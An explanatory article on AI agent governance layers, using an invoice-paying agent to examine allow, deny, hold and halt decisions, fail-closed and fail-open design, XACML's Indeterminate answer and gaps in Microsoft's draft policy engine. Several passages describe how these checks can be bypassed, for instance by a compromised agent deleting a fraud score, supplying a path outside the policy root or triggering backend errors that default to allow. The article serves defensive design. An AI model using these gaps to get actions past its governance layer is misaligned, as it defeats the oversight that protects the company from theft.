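# Halting when an AI governance layer cannot decide safely

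## What allow, deny and halt mean in an AI governance layer

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or moving money, and carries them out through other software. A governance layer is software outside the model that checks each proposed action before it takes effect. The layer usually returns one of two decisions, allow or deny. It returns a third, halt, when it cannot judge the action reliably, either because it lacks something it needs or because one of its own components has failed.

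Suppose an agent pays 200 supplier invoices an hour. A packaging firm sends an invoice for €4,800, and the agent matches it to a purchase order and proposes paying that amount to a specific account today. No money has moved yet. *Computation Is Not Authority* (2026), a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (the body behind many of the internet's technical standards), calls such a proposal a candidate act. Under the draft, a candidate act has no outside effect until separate components have verified the authority for that particular act.

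The layer's decision point judges the proposal by checking whether the firm is on the list of approved suppliers and whether the account number matches the one on file. The enforcement point then carries out the payment or blocks it accordingly. Zagarella (2026), in *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, traces this division of labour to the Common Open Policy Service, an internet protocol that predates AI agents, in which the enforcement point consulted the decision point before it acted. The arrangement works only if every payment has to go through the enforcement point. An agent with its own copy of the bank password could pay without approval, so Zagarella requires that no action can bypass the check.

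Besides allow, deny and halt, a governance layer can return hold, which suspends one action until another judge, usually a person, decides on it. The four answers differ in how they affect the packaging firm's payment, the payment after it and the agent.

| Answer | This payment | The next payment | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Goes to the bank | Gets its own check | Carries on |
| Deny | Stays unpaid, refused on its merits | Gets its own check | Hears of the refusal and carries on |
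| Hold | Waits for a person | Gets its own check, now or after the wait | Carries on or waits, depending on the design |
| Halt | Stays unpaid, with no verdict on it | Gets no check | Stops |

A denial leaves the agent running, often with advice on how to continue. *MetaPermit* (2026), which describes an access-control system for agents, gives the example of an agent that has to send a refund. The agent proposes a transfer to a recipient chosen by an attacker. The enforcement gate blocks that transfer and returns feedback that the input does not match the user's request and that the agent should continue only with the calls the original task needs. The gate then allows the real refund, which uses the same payment tool but has the right account and amount.

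A governance layer can hold an action even when nothing has gone wrong. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) includes a sample policy that escalates payments above a threshold. If the packaging firm had billed €48,000, a decision point that was working correctly could still pass the case to the finance manager, because the policy requires a person to review it. Systems differ in whether the agent waits for that review. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), the system scans the code the agent has written, finds the call to a sensitive tool and pauses execution until someone approves, so the agent waits. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) puts the request in a queue for a supervisor, so the agent could move on to the next invoice.

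The layer halts after sixty payments because the decision point finds that the digital fingerprint of its policy file doesn't match that of the version the company approved. Somebody may have edited the supplier list, or a disk may have failed. The mismatch is not evidence about invoice 61, but the layer still stops the process there. Invoice 61 stays unpaid, invoice 62 gets no verdict, and the agent stops working. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats a stop like this as a decision that itself needs governing. The organisation's governance body should own the condition that triggers it, rather than a developer burying it in the code as a constant, and the record should keep the condition, the time and the state of the interrupted task.

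### Judging the action and doubting the judge

Suppose the packaging firm's payment does not go through. If the decision point read the supplier list and the firm was not on it, the result is a deny, and the accounts department has learned something about the invoice. If the list would not load, the result is a halt, and the department has learned only that the layer could not decide whether to allow the payment.

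A layer that can only allow or deny has to return deny to block a payment, whether the invoice is bad or the layer cannot judge it. Someone who opens the log an hour later finds 200 denials and starts looking for 200 bad invoices, when the problem is one file. The agent is misled too, because feedback of the kind in *MetaPermit* presupposes that the layer was right and the proposal was wrong. An agent that receives it may drop a good invoice or look for another way to pay it, and each new attempt goes to the same broken layer.

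A list that somebody has tampered with is more dangerous than one that fails to load. When a list fails to load, the layer can at least refuse everything, but a tampered list also produces approvals. The packaging firm's name may still be there, next to a thief's account number, and denying invoice 61 does not stop invoice 62 from being approved. If there is reason to doubt the judge, its allows are as doubtful as its denies, so a halt covers the whole governed process, while a denial covers one action. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (Fernandez, 2026) draws the line between halt and denial in much the same place, though its HALT suspends a single action and then retries it, which is closer to a hold.

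Deny can cause harm when it blocks an action that would have prevented harm. For example, an agent might discover at 3.40 p.m. that a payment it queued that morning is going to an account that a fraudster substituted for the supplier's. The bank will release the money at four, so the agent proposes to cancel the payment. The decision point finds no rule that permits cancellations and returns deny. The bank then pays the fraudster, even though the governance layer worked as designed.

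Denial looked harmless with the packaging firm because doing nothing was harmless, since an unpaid invoice can usually wait until tomorrow. Here the harm was already on its way, and the proposed action would have prevented it. A halt at 3.40 would have been no better, because it would have stopped the agent while the bank went on working through its queue.

### Safe states and ways of failing

At 3.40 the company needed a safe state, which is a condition of the whole system in which the hazard is acceptably low and which the system can maintain without the failed part. In a lorry with air brakes, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off. If an air line splits, springs push the brakes on, and the lorry stops and stays stopped without air. But the whole system includes the lorry's surroundings, so a lorry stopped on a level crossing is not in a safe state, however well its brakes worked.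 For the invoice agent, the whole system includes the bank's queue, so stopping the agent while a fraudulent payment sits in that queue does not make the system safe either.

An invariant is a condition that must always hold for the layer's decisions to be valid. In a shop till, for example, the cash in the drawer should equal the opening float plus the cash takings minus the refunds. When it doesn't, the shopkeeper knows that the till's figures are unreliable, but not yet which sale went wrong. A governance layer's invariants include that the policy file is intact and that the log is unbroken.

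Designers also have to choose what happens to actions when the check itself fails. A fail-closed layer blocks them, while a fail-open layer lets them through unchecked. An electric gate is fail-closed if it stays shut in a power cut until someone cranks it open by hand, and fail-open if anyone can push it open. Which is safer depends on whether keeping burglars out matters more than letting the fire brigade in. Similarly, for the invoice agent, fail-closed is right for the payment to the packaging firm but wrong for the cancellation.

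A fail-operational system can sometimes avoid the choice because it keeps working after a fault, usually through redundancy, as a hospital does when its generator takes over from the mains. A company could run a second decision point on another server in case the first failed. But if both servers read the same corrupted policy file, they would make the same mistakes.

A spurious halt is one that occurs when nothing dangerous is happening. A latched halt stays in force until someone with authority resets it, just as the red emergency button on a factory machine stays pressed in until somebody releases it. That authority belongs to a principal, a named person whose registered key (a secret code that produces signatures nobody else can produce) can authorise a restart.

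A receipt is a signed record of one governance decision. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), each receipt ties one action to the exact policy that decided it, so an outsider can later run the same action through the same policy and check whether the decision is the same. A signed halt record states when and why the layer halted, with a digital signature that others can verify.

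### Where the default-deny rule comes from

The layer refused the cancellation because no rule permitted it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial on guarding information stored in multi-user computers, gives the classic statement of this approach. One of its eight design principles is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Saltzer and Schroeder credit E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965.

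Saltzer and Schroeder give two arguments for denying access by default. First, the designers of any large system will have thought too little about some of its objects, and for those a lack of permission is the safer starting point. Second, a mistake in a mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in one that lists what is forbidden tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency. The example is a good one partly because someone has worked out which people the door must stop and when it must let people through.

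The principle settles what to do when permission is missing, but not what to do when the checker is broken. Saltzer and Schroeder's remark about mistakes comes near this question, but it describes a tendency. A supplier list that has acquired a false entry is an exception, because the mechanism still works by permission and now permits the thief. The argument from quick detection is also weaker when software is refused, since an agent that cannot pay an invoice may go on to the next one without reporting the failure, whereas a clerk who cannot open a file complains to somebody.

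Later designs have extended the principle to cover failures of the layer's own parts. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) implements fail-safe defaults as a fail-closed rule, under which no action proceeds unless every applicable enforcement component has positively confirmed its part of the decision. This prevents a payment from going through when a component has failed. The rule does not settle whether the agent should keep proposing payments to a layer in that condition, and it does not help with the cancellation, where blocking the action causes the harm.

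Saltzer and Schroeder also thought that refusal could do harm. They list unauthorised denial of use as a kind of security violation, alongside the theft and alteration of information, and give causing a system to crash as an example. An attacker who can make a governance layer deny or halt at will has committed a similar violation.

### The words are not settled

Many systems have no separate halt and use deny or escalation instead. Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine, returns "undefined" or falls back on deny when data it needs is missing, as Fernandez points out. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running tool-using agents, has ALLOW, DENY and PROMPT, which asks for confirmation. *Agent Control Protocol* has APPROVED, DENIED and ESCALATED.

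The rules in *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a governance system for companies' agents, show how the folding works in practice. The system denies an action if any matching rule denies it. Otherwise, it sends the action to review if a matching rule requires review, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule matches. It allows everything else. An action that nobody foresaw therefore goes to a person, whereas the 1975 principle would have refused it. This is arguably an improvement, since a reviewer who looked before four would have seen the cancellation. But actions with missing evidence also go to review, so if the connection to the purchase-order database drops, the reviewer receives all 200 invoices an hour, and they all look like difficult cases.

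Other designs mark the difference in some way. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) has a separate outcome, Failed, for when the layer cannot complete one of its mandatory duties. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) lists "deferred under uncertainty" separately from "held for approval" and "denied". Tallam thinks allow and deny are too limited for agents and adds six more outcomes (pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and rollback), though none of the six names refers specifically to a fault in the layer itself.

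Even where the word halt appears, it can mean something else. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) proposes a standard signal that computer systems could send to visiting agents, in which deny means that an agent should not start and halt means that it should stop at once. Its example is a halt requested by an operator, which doesn't imply doubt about anyone's judgment. Under the same proposal, a signal that the agent cannot read counts as a deny. In a later paper, *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, published in September, Fernandez (2026) reserves DENY for a person's decision not to let a halted system resume, although in May the same author had used deny for a verdict from software.

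## How a governance layer finds that it cannot decide, and what it then returns

A governance layer may be unable to give a reliable verdict because the action is doubtful, the check has failed, or an invariant no longer holds. These conditions show up in different places, so the layer needs different ways to detect them, and they also call for different answers.

| Condition | Example | How the layer detects it | Suitable answer |
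|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the action | The packaging firm's invoice has no purchase order | The decision point finds a gap while applying its rules | Hold |
| Failure of the check | The decision point does not reply | The enforcement point's timer runs out | Block the payment and retry, then halt if the failure persists |
| Failure of an invariant | The policy file has changed | The file's fingerprint differs from the approved one | Halt |

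### Doubt about the action

When an invoice arrives without a purchase order, a properly working decision point loads its rules, looks for the order and finds none. It can detect this only if the rules specify the evidence they need and the software has an explicit outcome for actions that no rule covers. Without that outcome, the code falls through to whichever branch comes last.

Hold is usually the best answer, because a person can find the purchase order or decide that the invoice doesn't need one. Deny is better when the agent can supply the missing item itself, since the refusal can specify what to attach. A halt would also stop that hour's other invoices, which have their paperwork.

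*VeriWeave Govern* sends an action to review when required evidence is missing or no rule matches. The developers removed these two conditions one at a time and ran the system on 60,000 synthetic cases whose correct answers they had fixed in advance. The full system never allowed an action that it should have reviewed or denied, but this means little because the correct answers followed the same rules about evidence and review that the system enforces. The system wrongly allowed 12.84% of all cases when unmatched actions no longer went to review, and 28.73% without the evidence check. These error rates are more informative, though they depend on how many unfamiliar and poorly documented actions the developers included.

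The same developers also measured how often VeriWeave sends acceptable actions to review. They wrote 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law and gave them to two people, who worked separately and agreed on every case. The two would have allowed 80 of the actions. VeriWeave sent 30 of those 80 to review, while Gemma 4 31B, a language model that judged the same cases, sent only one. Neither system allowed anything that the two people would have stopped, so VeriWeave's extra caution made it no safer on this small set. At the same rate, 75 of 200 good invoices an hour at the invoice company would wait for a person, who would have 48 seconds for each. The developers attribute the 30 cases to a policy that was more cautious than the two reviewers, and they propose writing more specific rules rather than loosening the conditions for review.

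### Failure of the check

A decision point that has crashed can't report the crash, so the enforcement point has to detect it. It needs a timer for replies that never come, a handler for exceptions (errors that interrupt a program) and a strict parser that rejects any reply in an unexpected form. *PolicyGuard*, for example, blocks an action when 10 seconds pass without a verdict. The strict parser matters most when the decision point is a language model, which may answer "this looks fine" instead of "allow" or "deny".

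The right response depends on whether the fault lies in the invoice or in the checker. If a supplier's name contains a character that crashes the decision point every time, while every other invoice goes through, the layer should hold that invoice and carry on. If the supplier database is down, every invoice will fail, and the layer should halt. One way to tell the difference is to submit a test invoice with a known correct verdict straight after the failure. If the decision point gets it right, the fault probably lies in the original invoice.

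A single timeout doesn't justify a halt, because networks lose messages and a second attempt often works. Halting on the first failure would also be a security risk, because anyone able to send the company an invoice could stop the agent from paying suppliers by sending a malformed one.

### Failure of an invariant

The layer detects a broken invariant by comparing something it is using with a reference that the same fault or intruder could not also have changed. For the policy file, the reference is a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if any character in the file changes. If the approved hash is stored in the same folder as the policy, someone who edits the policy can also replace the hash.

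If the layer checks the hash every ten minutes, the agent can make about 33 payments under an altered policy before the layer detects the change. A mismatch therefore casts doubt on past approvals as well as future ones. If the layer finds the mismatch after payment 60 and the last successful comparison came after payment 48, someone has to review the twelve payments in between. Denying invoice 61 would not correct any of those twelve, which is another reason to halt.

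The log needs a similar comparison. *VeriWeave Govern* computes a hash for each record R_i as h_i = SHA256(h_{i−1} ‖ R_i), where SHA256 is a standard hash function and ‖ joins the previous hash to the new record. If someone alters record 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the one used to compute record 41's hash. But someone who controls the whole store can recompute every hash from record 40 onwards. The developers therefore require the company to keep the latest hash somewhere else or to authenticate it with a secret key.

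A log can pass this test and still give the wrong policy version for a decision. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* covers record-keeping in the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of components for controlling agents. A record can name the version of the policy behind a decision, but version 1.0 of the specification leaves that field out of the hash, so someone could edit it without breaking the hash chain. Microsoft warns against relying on the field to detect tampering and plans to include it in the hash in version 1.1.

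Microsoft also requires that logging never delay a decision. Events wait in a queue that holds 1,024 by default, and when the queue is full, the software discards the oldest event and counts the loss. The agent could keep paying suppliers while records of earlier payments disappear. That is reasonable if the log is for later analysis, but a company that treats a complete log as an invariant would want the agent to halt. The specification recommends halting an agent after a critical-severity event, but none of its four decision outcomes (allow, deny, escalate and warn) does this, so another component has to stop the agent.

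A layer can also look for disagreement between checks that should agree. *VeriWeave Govern* is built so that the same action, evidence and policy version always produce the same decision. A company could therefore rerun yesterday's invoices under yesterday's policy and compare the results. A different decision would mean that something had changed when it shouldn't have. Two decision points could also judge each invoice. If they disagree, at least one is wrong and the layer can't determine which, so it should halt. A third decision point would allow a vote, as in some industrial control systems.

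### XACML's fourth answer

Access-control engineers had a name for the inability to decide before AI agents needed one. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) is the corrected text of a 2013 standard from an industry consortium. It gives the decision point four possible answers:

- Permit and Deny, which correspond to allow and deny;
- NotApplicable, which means that no policy matched the request;
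- Indeterminate, which means that the decision point could not reach a decision.

An Indeterminate answer can carry a status code that gives the reason, such as a missing attribute, a syntax error in the policy or a processing error like division by zero. An attribute is a fact about the request, such as the amount or the supplier's name. If one is missing, the decision point may list what it needs, and the enforcement point may resend the request with that information added. The decision point must not ask for anything the original request already supplied, which keeps the exchange from going on forever. For example, an invoice without a purchase order number could be held until software, rather than a person, supplies the number.

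A missing attribute doesn't always lead to Indeterminate. The policy writer can require an attribute to be present, but attributes are optional by default. If an optional attribute is missing, the decision point treats it as an empty collection of values, and a comparison with an empty collection is false. Suppose one rule denies payments to accounts with a fraud flag, and a request arrives with no information about the flag. Under the default, the fraud rule doesn't match, no error occurs, and another rule can permit the payment.

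OASIS warns about missing facts with the example of a policy that permits access unless the person is a credit risk. If the decision point doesn't know whether the person is one, it may grant access that it should have refused. The danger is specific to rules that forbid things, because a missing fact stops the rule from working and lets the request through. When a missing fact stops a permitting rule from working, the request is blocked.

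### An error that matters and one that does not

In XACML, an error doesn't always prevent a decision. Suppose the company's policy has three rules. The supplier rule permits a payment if the firm is on the approved list. The contract rule permits a payment under a standing contract. The fraud rule denies a payment if the account appears in a fraud register. The policy combines them with the deny-overrides algorithm, in which a single Deny overrides any number of Permits.

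When a rule fails with an error, the algorithm records what the rule might have returned. It labels a failed permitting rule Indeterminate{P} and a failed denying rule Indeterminate{D}. The label Indeterminate{DP} marks a result that could have been either permit or deny.

Suppose first that the contract database is down when the packaging firm's invoice arrives. The three rules give these results:

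- The supplier rule returns Permit, because the firm is on the list.
- The contract rule returns Indeterminate{P}, because it can't read the contracts.
- The fraud rule returns NotApplicable, because the register loads and the account isn't in it.

The algorithm finds no Deny and no error in a rule that could have returned one, so it returns Permit. The contract rule could only have added a second Permit, so its failure does not change the result.

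Now suppose that the contract database works but the fraud register won't load:

- The supplier rule returns Permit again.
- The contract rule returns NotApplicable, because the firm has no standing contract.
- The fraud rule returns Indeterminate{D}.

This time the error may have prevented a Deny, which would have overridden the Permit. The algorithm returns Indeterminate{DP} because, if the register had been working, the result would have been Deny if the account was in it and Permit if it wasn't.

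An alternative is to return Deny whenever a denying rule fails. In a 2008 message to the OASIS committee, a participant objected that nobody could then tell a real Deny from a potential one, which is the problem with the 200 denials in the invoice log. The participant proposed attaching the possible effect to the Indeterminate answer instead, much as version 3.0 does inside the decision point.

The decision point has to remove the labels from its final answer, so the enforcement point receives the same Indeterminate whether the fraud register was the only obstacle or no rule would have permitted the payment anyway.

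The choice of algorithm can undo this care. The deny-unless-permit algorithm returns Permit if it finds any Permit and Deny otherwise, so it never returns Indeterminate. OASIS recommends it for the top level of a set of policies, where it would turn the Indeterminate from the second case into a Deny. But if a policy writer applied it directly to the three rules, it would ignore the error caused by the fraud register failing to load and approve the payment based on the supplier rule's Permit.

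### How the enforcement point turns Indeterminate into an action

In XACML, the enforcement point's bias determines whether it pays when the decision is Indeterminate. With the fraud register down, a deny-biased enforcement point would leave the packaging firm unpaid, because it allows a request only on a Permit. A permit-biased one would pay the firm, because it blocks a request only on a Deny. XACML also has a base type, but OASIS leaves its response to Indeterminate undefined.

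The standard is inconsistent on this point. A note in its security guidance states that an enforcement point must refuse access unless it receives an explicit Permit, but this is true only of deny-biased enforcement points. A developer who read only the note could easily assume that every conforming product fails closed.

Bias applies to NotApplicable as well. No rule covered the cancellation at 3.40 p.m., so a deny-biased enforcement point would have blocked it and a permit-biased one would have let it through. A company could put payments behind a deny-biased point and cancellations behind a permit-biased one. An attacker might then cancel genuine payments, but a late payment is usually easier to fix than a stolen one.

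The drawback of a biased enforcement point is that it responds the same way to "no rule covers this" and "the fraud register is down". OASIS allows it to consult another decision point or resubmit the request before it acts. A careful design would use that freedom to read the status code first, then send requests with a missing purchase order to a person and processing errors to an engineer.

An Indeterminate answer is also narrower than a halt, because it applies to one request and the decision point evaluates the next one afresh. If the fraud register were down all afternoon, the company could receive 200 Indeterminate answers an hour while the agent kept proposing payments. A separate component would have to count those answers and stop the agent. OASIS has kept the same four possible answers in its draft of a related language, ACAL 1.0.

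### Microsoft's fail-closed rule and its gaps

Microsoft's toolkit has a firm fail-closed rule but can still let actions through when something breaks. In Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026), a design decision record from April, the developers chose to deny an action after any error in evaluating it. Their main reason was that an attacker could otherwise get past every rule by deliberately causing errors, for instance by sending malformed data or exhausting the engine's resources. They provided no setting that turns this rule off.

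They accepted that a mistake in a policy would block legitimate actions until someone fixed it. Their reason was the one Saltzer and Schroeder gave in 1975, that people notice wrongful refusals sooner than wrongful approvals.

Section 16 of Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification dated 16 May, says that the engine must deny an action after any unhandled exception and must not allow an action when it can't determine whether the policy permits it. The section explicitly includes errors in communicating with external backends, which are separate policy programs, such as Open Policy Agent, that the engine consults when none of its own rules matches.

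Under Section 14.3, however, the engine skips any backend that returns an error and tries the next. If every backend returns an error, the engine applies the default action, which Section 3.2 sets to "allow" unless the policy's author chooses otherwise.

Suppose the company keeps its supplier check in Open Policy Agent and leaves the default alone. The server goes down, and the packaging firm's invoice arrives:

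1. The engine looks through its own rules and finds no match.
2. It calls the backend software, which can't reach the server.
3. The backend software catches the failure and returns a tidy error message.
4. The engine skips the backend and finds no others.
5. It applies the default and allows the payment.

If the backend software had crashed at step 3 instead of returning a message, the exception would have reached the engine and Section 16 would have required a denial. The same outage therefore leads to a denial if the backend software crashes, but to an unsafe result if it handles the error properly. The two sections are consistent if Section 16 covers only unhandled exceptions. But the payment still goes through without a supplier check, and the April decision listed backend timeouts among the errors that should lead to denial.

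A company can close this gap by setting the default to deny. That change would also block every action that no rule covers, so the company would have to write rules for everything its agent legitimately does.

### The suspicious path

The draft has another gap in how the engine finds policies. A company can store policies in a hierarchy of folders. To collect the policies that apply to an action, the engine starts at the file or folder the action concerns and works up to a root folder. An attacker might supply a path that leads outside the root to try to make the engine load a policy the attacker wrote. To block this, Section 12.4 says that the engine, given such a path, must refuse to look for policies and must return an empty chain, meaning a list with no policies.

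The engine then has no rules to apply, so it needs a default. Under Section 7.3, the default is allow when the engine isn't using folders and has loaded no policy. When it is using folders, the default comes from the last policy in the chain. An empty chain has no last policy, and the draft provides no default for that case.

If a programmer fills the gap with the rule for an engine without folders, the software will allow the action unless a backend denies it first. An attacker could then escape every folder policy by giving a path outside the root. Another programmer's code might try to read the last item of an empty list, causing an exception and triggering the denial that Section 16 requires. Microsoft wrote the specification for implementations in five programming languages, so such divergence is a realistic risk. The draft does handle a similar case elsewhere, by requiring the part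 that resolves conflicts between policies to raise an error when it receives no candidate decisions.

### Missing data that causes no error

Some failures in the draft never become errors. If a condition refers to a field that doesn't exist, the condition is false and the engine must not raise an exception. This is also XACML's default for missing attributes, but XACML lets a policy mark an attribute as required and the draft does not. A rule that denies payments with a fraud score above 0.8 therefore does nothing when the score is missing. If no other rule matches and no backend decides, the default allows the payment.

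Data of the wrong type can have the same effect. Suppose a rule denies payments above €10,000, and the amount arrives as text instead of a number. The draft lets each implementation choose the result of that comparison, as long as the comparison doesn't raise an unhandled exception. An implementation that treats the comparison as false would let a €48,000 payment past the rule.

These cases matter for security because the agent may influence the data. Microsoft warns that if the software supplying the data runs in the same process as the agent, a compromised agent could tamper with it. Deleting the fraud score would then be enough, without the agent having to forge a low one.

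*VeriWeave Govern* addresses part of this problem with a property called evidence monotonicity. If no rule denies an action, removing a required piece of evidence can turn an allow into a review but can never create a new allow. This doesn't by itself protect a denying rule that depends on some other fact about the request, so the designer still has to make those facts compulsory.

### What changed after the May draft

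By June 2026, Microsoft had announced that the next version of the toolkit would adopt the Agent Control Specification (ACS) as its policy language. ACS defines eight points at which the layer can check an agent as it works, including just before and just after a tool call. Its verdicts are allow, warn, deny and escalate. The May draft had no equivalent of escalate, and where a company required human approval for tool calls, the standard component denied them.

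ACS appears to close the gap for failed backends. In a tutorial for the new version, Microsoft lists failures of the policy dispatcher, which passes requests to a policy engine, among the faults that produce a deny verdict. The tutorial also has the reader point a setting at a missing field, which makes ACS block the call instead of treating the field as a condition that didn't match.

The denial also carries a label. Under ACS, Microsoft reserves one kind of reason for runtime errors, so someone reading the log can tell the invoices that broke a rule from those the engine failed to judge. The May draft had a similar marker in its audit entries. Neither version stops the agent, but a company could use either to build a halt by having another program watch for the label and stop the agent after, say, three errors in a row.

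The treatment of suspicious paths is less clear. According to the documentation for *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the software now finds and merges the folder policies before the engine starts, so the engine always receives one complete set of instructions. Whether a path outside the root leads to a denial therefore depends on the rules for this merging step, which Microsoft keeps in a separate document.

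Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, lists a community plug-in that connects it to Microsoft's toolkit. Unlike the May draft, the plug-in denies any action that no policy matches. If a company moved its invoice agent from the draft's default to this plug-in, payments that used to go through could fail even though nobody had changed a rule about payments.

### Which actions should survive a failed check

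*Governed MCP* applies the fail-closed rule to every tool call that an agent makes through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting language models to tools. It denies all of these calls while its policy engine is down. This avoids the gap in Microsoft's draft, since no default can let a payment through. The effect is close to a halt, but the agent keeps running and may spend the outage proposing payments that it cannot get approved. The rule would also block the cancellation at 3.40 p.m.

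For such cases, *AuthGuard-R* keeps a small set of emergency actions that someone has authorised in advance. For the invoice agent, that set might contain "cancel a queued payment" and "alert the finance manager". The company would choose these actions with time to consider how a thief might misuse them, instead of leaving the choice to a default during an outage. The set has to stay small because an attacker could use any action in it after knocking out the policy engine. It also has to work without the failed component, so the layer can't rely on reading the list from the same unreachable server.

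The deterministic gates in *Reason Less, Verify More*, which are fixed checks in ordinary code, deliberately fail open, meaning that a broken gate lets everything through. This can be sensible when a gate supplements other controls. The agent is then no less safe than it was before the gate was added, whereas a broken gate that blocked everything would stop work the other controls had approved. The argument fails if people have come to rely on the gate. If the company has stopped checking account numbers by hand because a gate does it, nobody checks them when the gate breaks.

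A company can therefore let some checks within one layer fail open and make others fail closed. The check on account numbers should fail closed, since it may be the company's only protection against theft. A check that flags unusual wording in an invoice's description could fail open, provided the failure appears in the log and somebody repairs the check.

### Faults that nobody detects

All these rules apply only after the layer has noticed a problem. *Ghost in the Context* tested what happens when it doesn't. Some systems put their policy in the text that a language model reads before it acts, but a model can read only a limited amount. In an overload test, a system that proceeded with whatever text fit ran all 48 cases without the policy and never gave a warning. With a preflight check, which confirms that the policy is in place before the start, no case ran without it.

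The check also stopped 23 cases in which the raw policy would have fitted, so it blocked some work that might have been safe. For payments, that is probably an acceptable trade-off, because the company can rerun a blocked case with less text but may never learn that an agent worked without its policy. The result comes from a deliberate overload, so it doesn't show how often policies are missing in ordinary use.

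The preflight check works because it is easy to test whether a policy is present, but many faults are harder to recognise. A study of embodied agents, which control robots or other physical devices, reported that its checks missed 38.7% of the cases they should have flagged. Failing closed would not have helped in those cases, because no check reported anything wrong.

The same problem can affect the invoice agent. If a clerk enters a thief's account number before the company approves the supplier list, the approved fingerprint covers the false entry. The file then passes its integrity check, the decision point replies on time, and the account on the invoice matches the one on file, so the layer returns "allow".

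## When halting is better than allowing or denying

When a governance layer detects a problem, the best response depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do. The calculation is simplest when the layer works properly and only one invoice is in doubt. A similar calculation shows when a company should stop trusting the layer and halt.

### One doubtful invoice

Suppose an invoice in the packaging firm's name arrives without a purchase order. Let p be the probability that paying it would be harmful, for instance because a fraudster sent it. Let L be the loss from allowing a harmful payment, B the cost of refusing a good one, such as a late fee, and H the cost of holding the payment until a person decides.

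Allowing the payment costs pL on average, because the company loses L only if the payment is harmful. Denying it costs (1 − p)B on average. Holding it costs H whether the invoice is good or bad, assuming that the person decides correctly.

Hold is cheaper than allow when H < pL, which means that p > H/L. It is cheaper than deny when H < (1 − p)B, which means that p < 1 − H/B. Hold is therefore best when

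H/L < p < 1 − H/B.

No value of p satisfies this unless H/L < 1 − H/B, which rearranges to H < LB/(L + B). If a review costs more than LB/(L + B), the company should never ask for one.

Suppose L is €10,000, B is €100 and H is €20. The layer should then allow the payment if p is below 0.002, hold it if p is between 0.002 and 0.8, and deny it if p is above 0.8.

| Probability of harm | Cost of allow | Cost of deny | Cost of hold | Cheapest answer |
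|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | €10 | €99.90 | €20 | Allow |
| 0.01 | €100 | €99 | €20 | Hold |
| 0.5 | €5,000 | €50 | €20 | Hold |
| 0.9 | €9,000 | €10 | €20 | Deny |

A layer without hold has a single threshold, where pL = (1 − p)B, so p = B/(L + B), or about 0.0099. It would refuse every invoice with a 2% chance of being harmful, although 49 in 50 of these would be good. Each refusal would cost €98 on average, compared with €20 for a review.

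This is Chow's rule, which comes from research on machines that read printed characters and can reject a smudged letter instead of guessing. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, although *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the cost-based model to a 1970 paper by Chow. In the simplest version, either kind of mistake has weight 1 and a rejection has weight c, so the machine rejects when p is between c and 1 − c.

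*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the machine only has to determine which side of each threshold p is on. Once a decision point has established that p is above 0.8, it can deny the payment without working out whether p is 0.85 or 0.95.

The lower threshold is harder to use because the company would need about 1,500 similar payments, none of them harmful, to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 500 is harmful. At ten such payments a month, that would take more than twelve years.

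### What changes the thresholds

Reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer misses one harmful invoice in ten, holding an invoice costs H + 0.1pL, because some harmful invoices still get through. The lower threshold barely moves, but the upper one falls from 0.8 to about 0.073. An invoice with a 50% chance of being harmful would cost €520 to hold and only €50 to deny. The layer should therefore send fewer invoices to a tired reviewer and deny more. A reviewer with 48 seconds per invoice, as in the VeriWeave example, could easily be that unreliable.

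The costs also depend on the action. For the cancellation at 3.40 p.m., wrongly allowing it would delay a genuine payment, while wrongly refusing it would leave the money with a fraudster. If L is €100 and B is €10,000, the single threshold is about 0.99, so the layer should cancel unless it is at least 99% sure that the queued payment is genuine. Holding does little harm if somebody can answer before 4 p.m., but otherwise it has the same effect as denying.

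Being able to reverse an action lowers L. If the bank could recover all but €500 of a harmful payment, the threshold for holding it would rise from 0.002 to 0.04. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti et al., 2026) applies this idea in a controller with seven possible responses. An engineer classifies each type of action as reversible, compensable or irreversible. Given the same level of doubt, the controller may let a reversible action proceed under observation but send an irreversible one to a reviewer.

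The probability of harm can also change between approval and payment. In the paper's example, an agent may approve insurance claims below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one for $4,800. A revised estimate of $7,200 arrives before the payment goes out. The controller cancels the earlier permission, reassesses the claim and sends it to a senior reviewer.

Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases, and the controller found 15 approvals that later events had made invalid. It stopped 14 before they took effect and compensated for the other. The researchers compared the controller with a system that, by design, never rechecked approvals, so the result shows how the mechanism works but not that it beats other ways of checking just before payment. Some of the researchers also work for a vendor.

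### Why agents seldom hold back by themselves

An agent could apply Chow's rule itself by not proposing doubtful payments, but tests suggest that agents do this poorly. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, one task called for action, and the other was the same except for one change, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence, that meant the agent should refuse or ask a question. On average, the agents passed 80.6% of the tasks that called for action but only 59.1% of the others. The best model got both tasks right in 59.5% of the pairs. The study dates from spring 2026, so newer models may do better.

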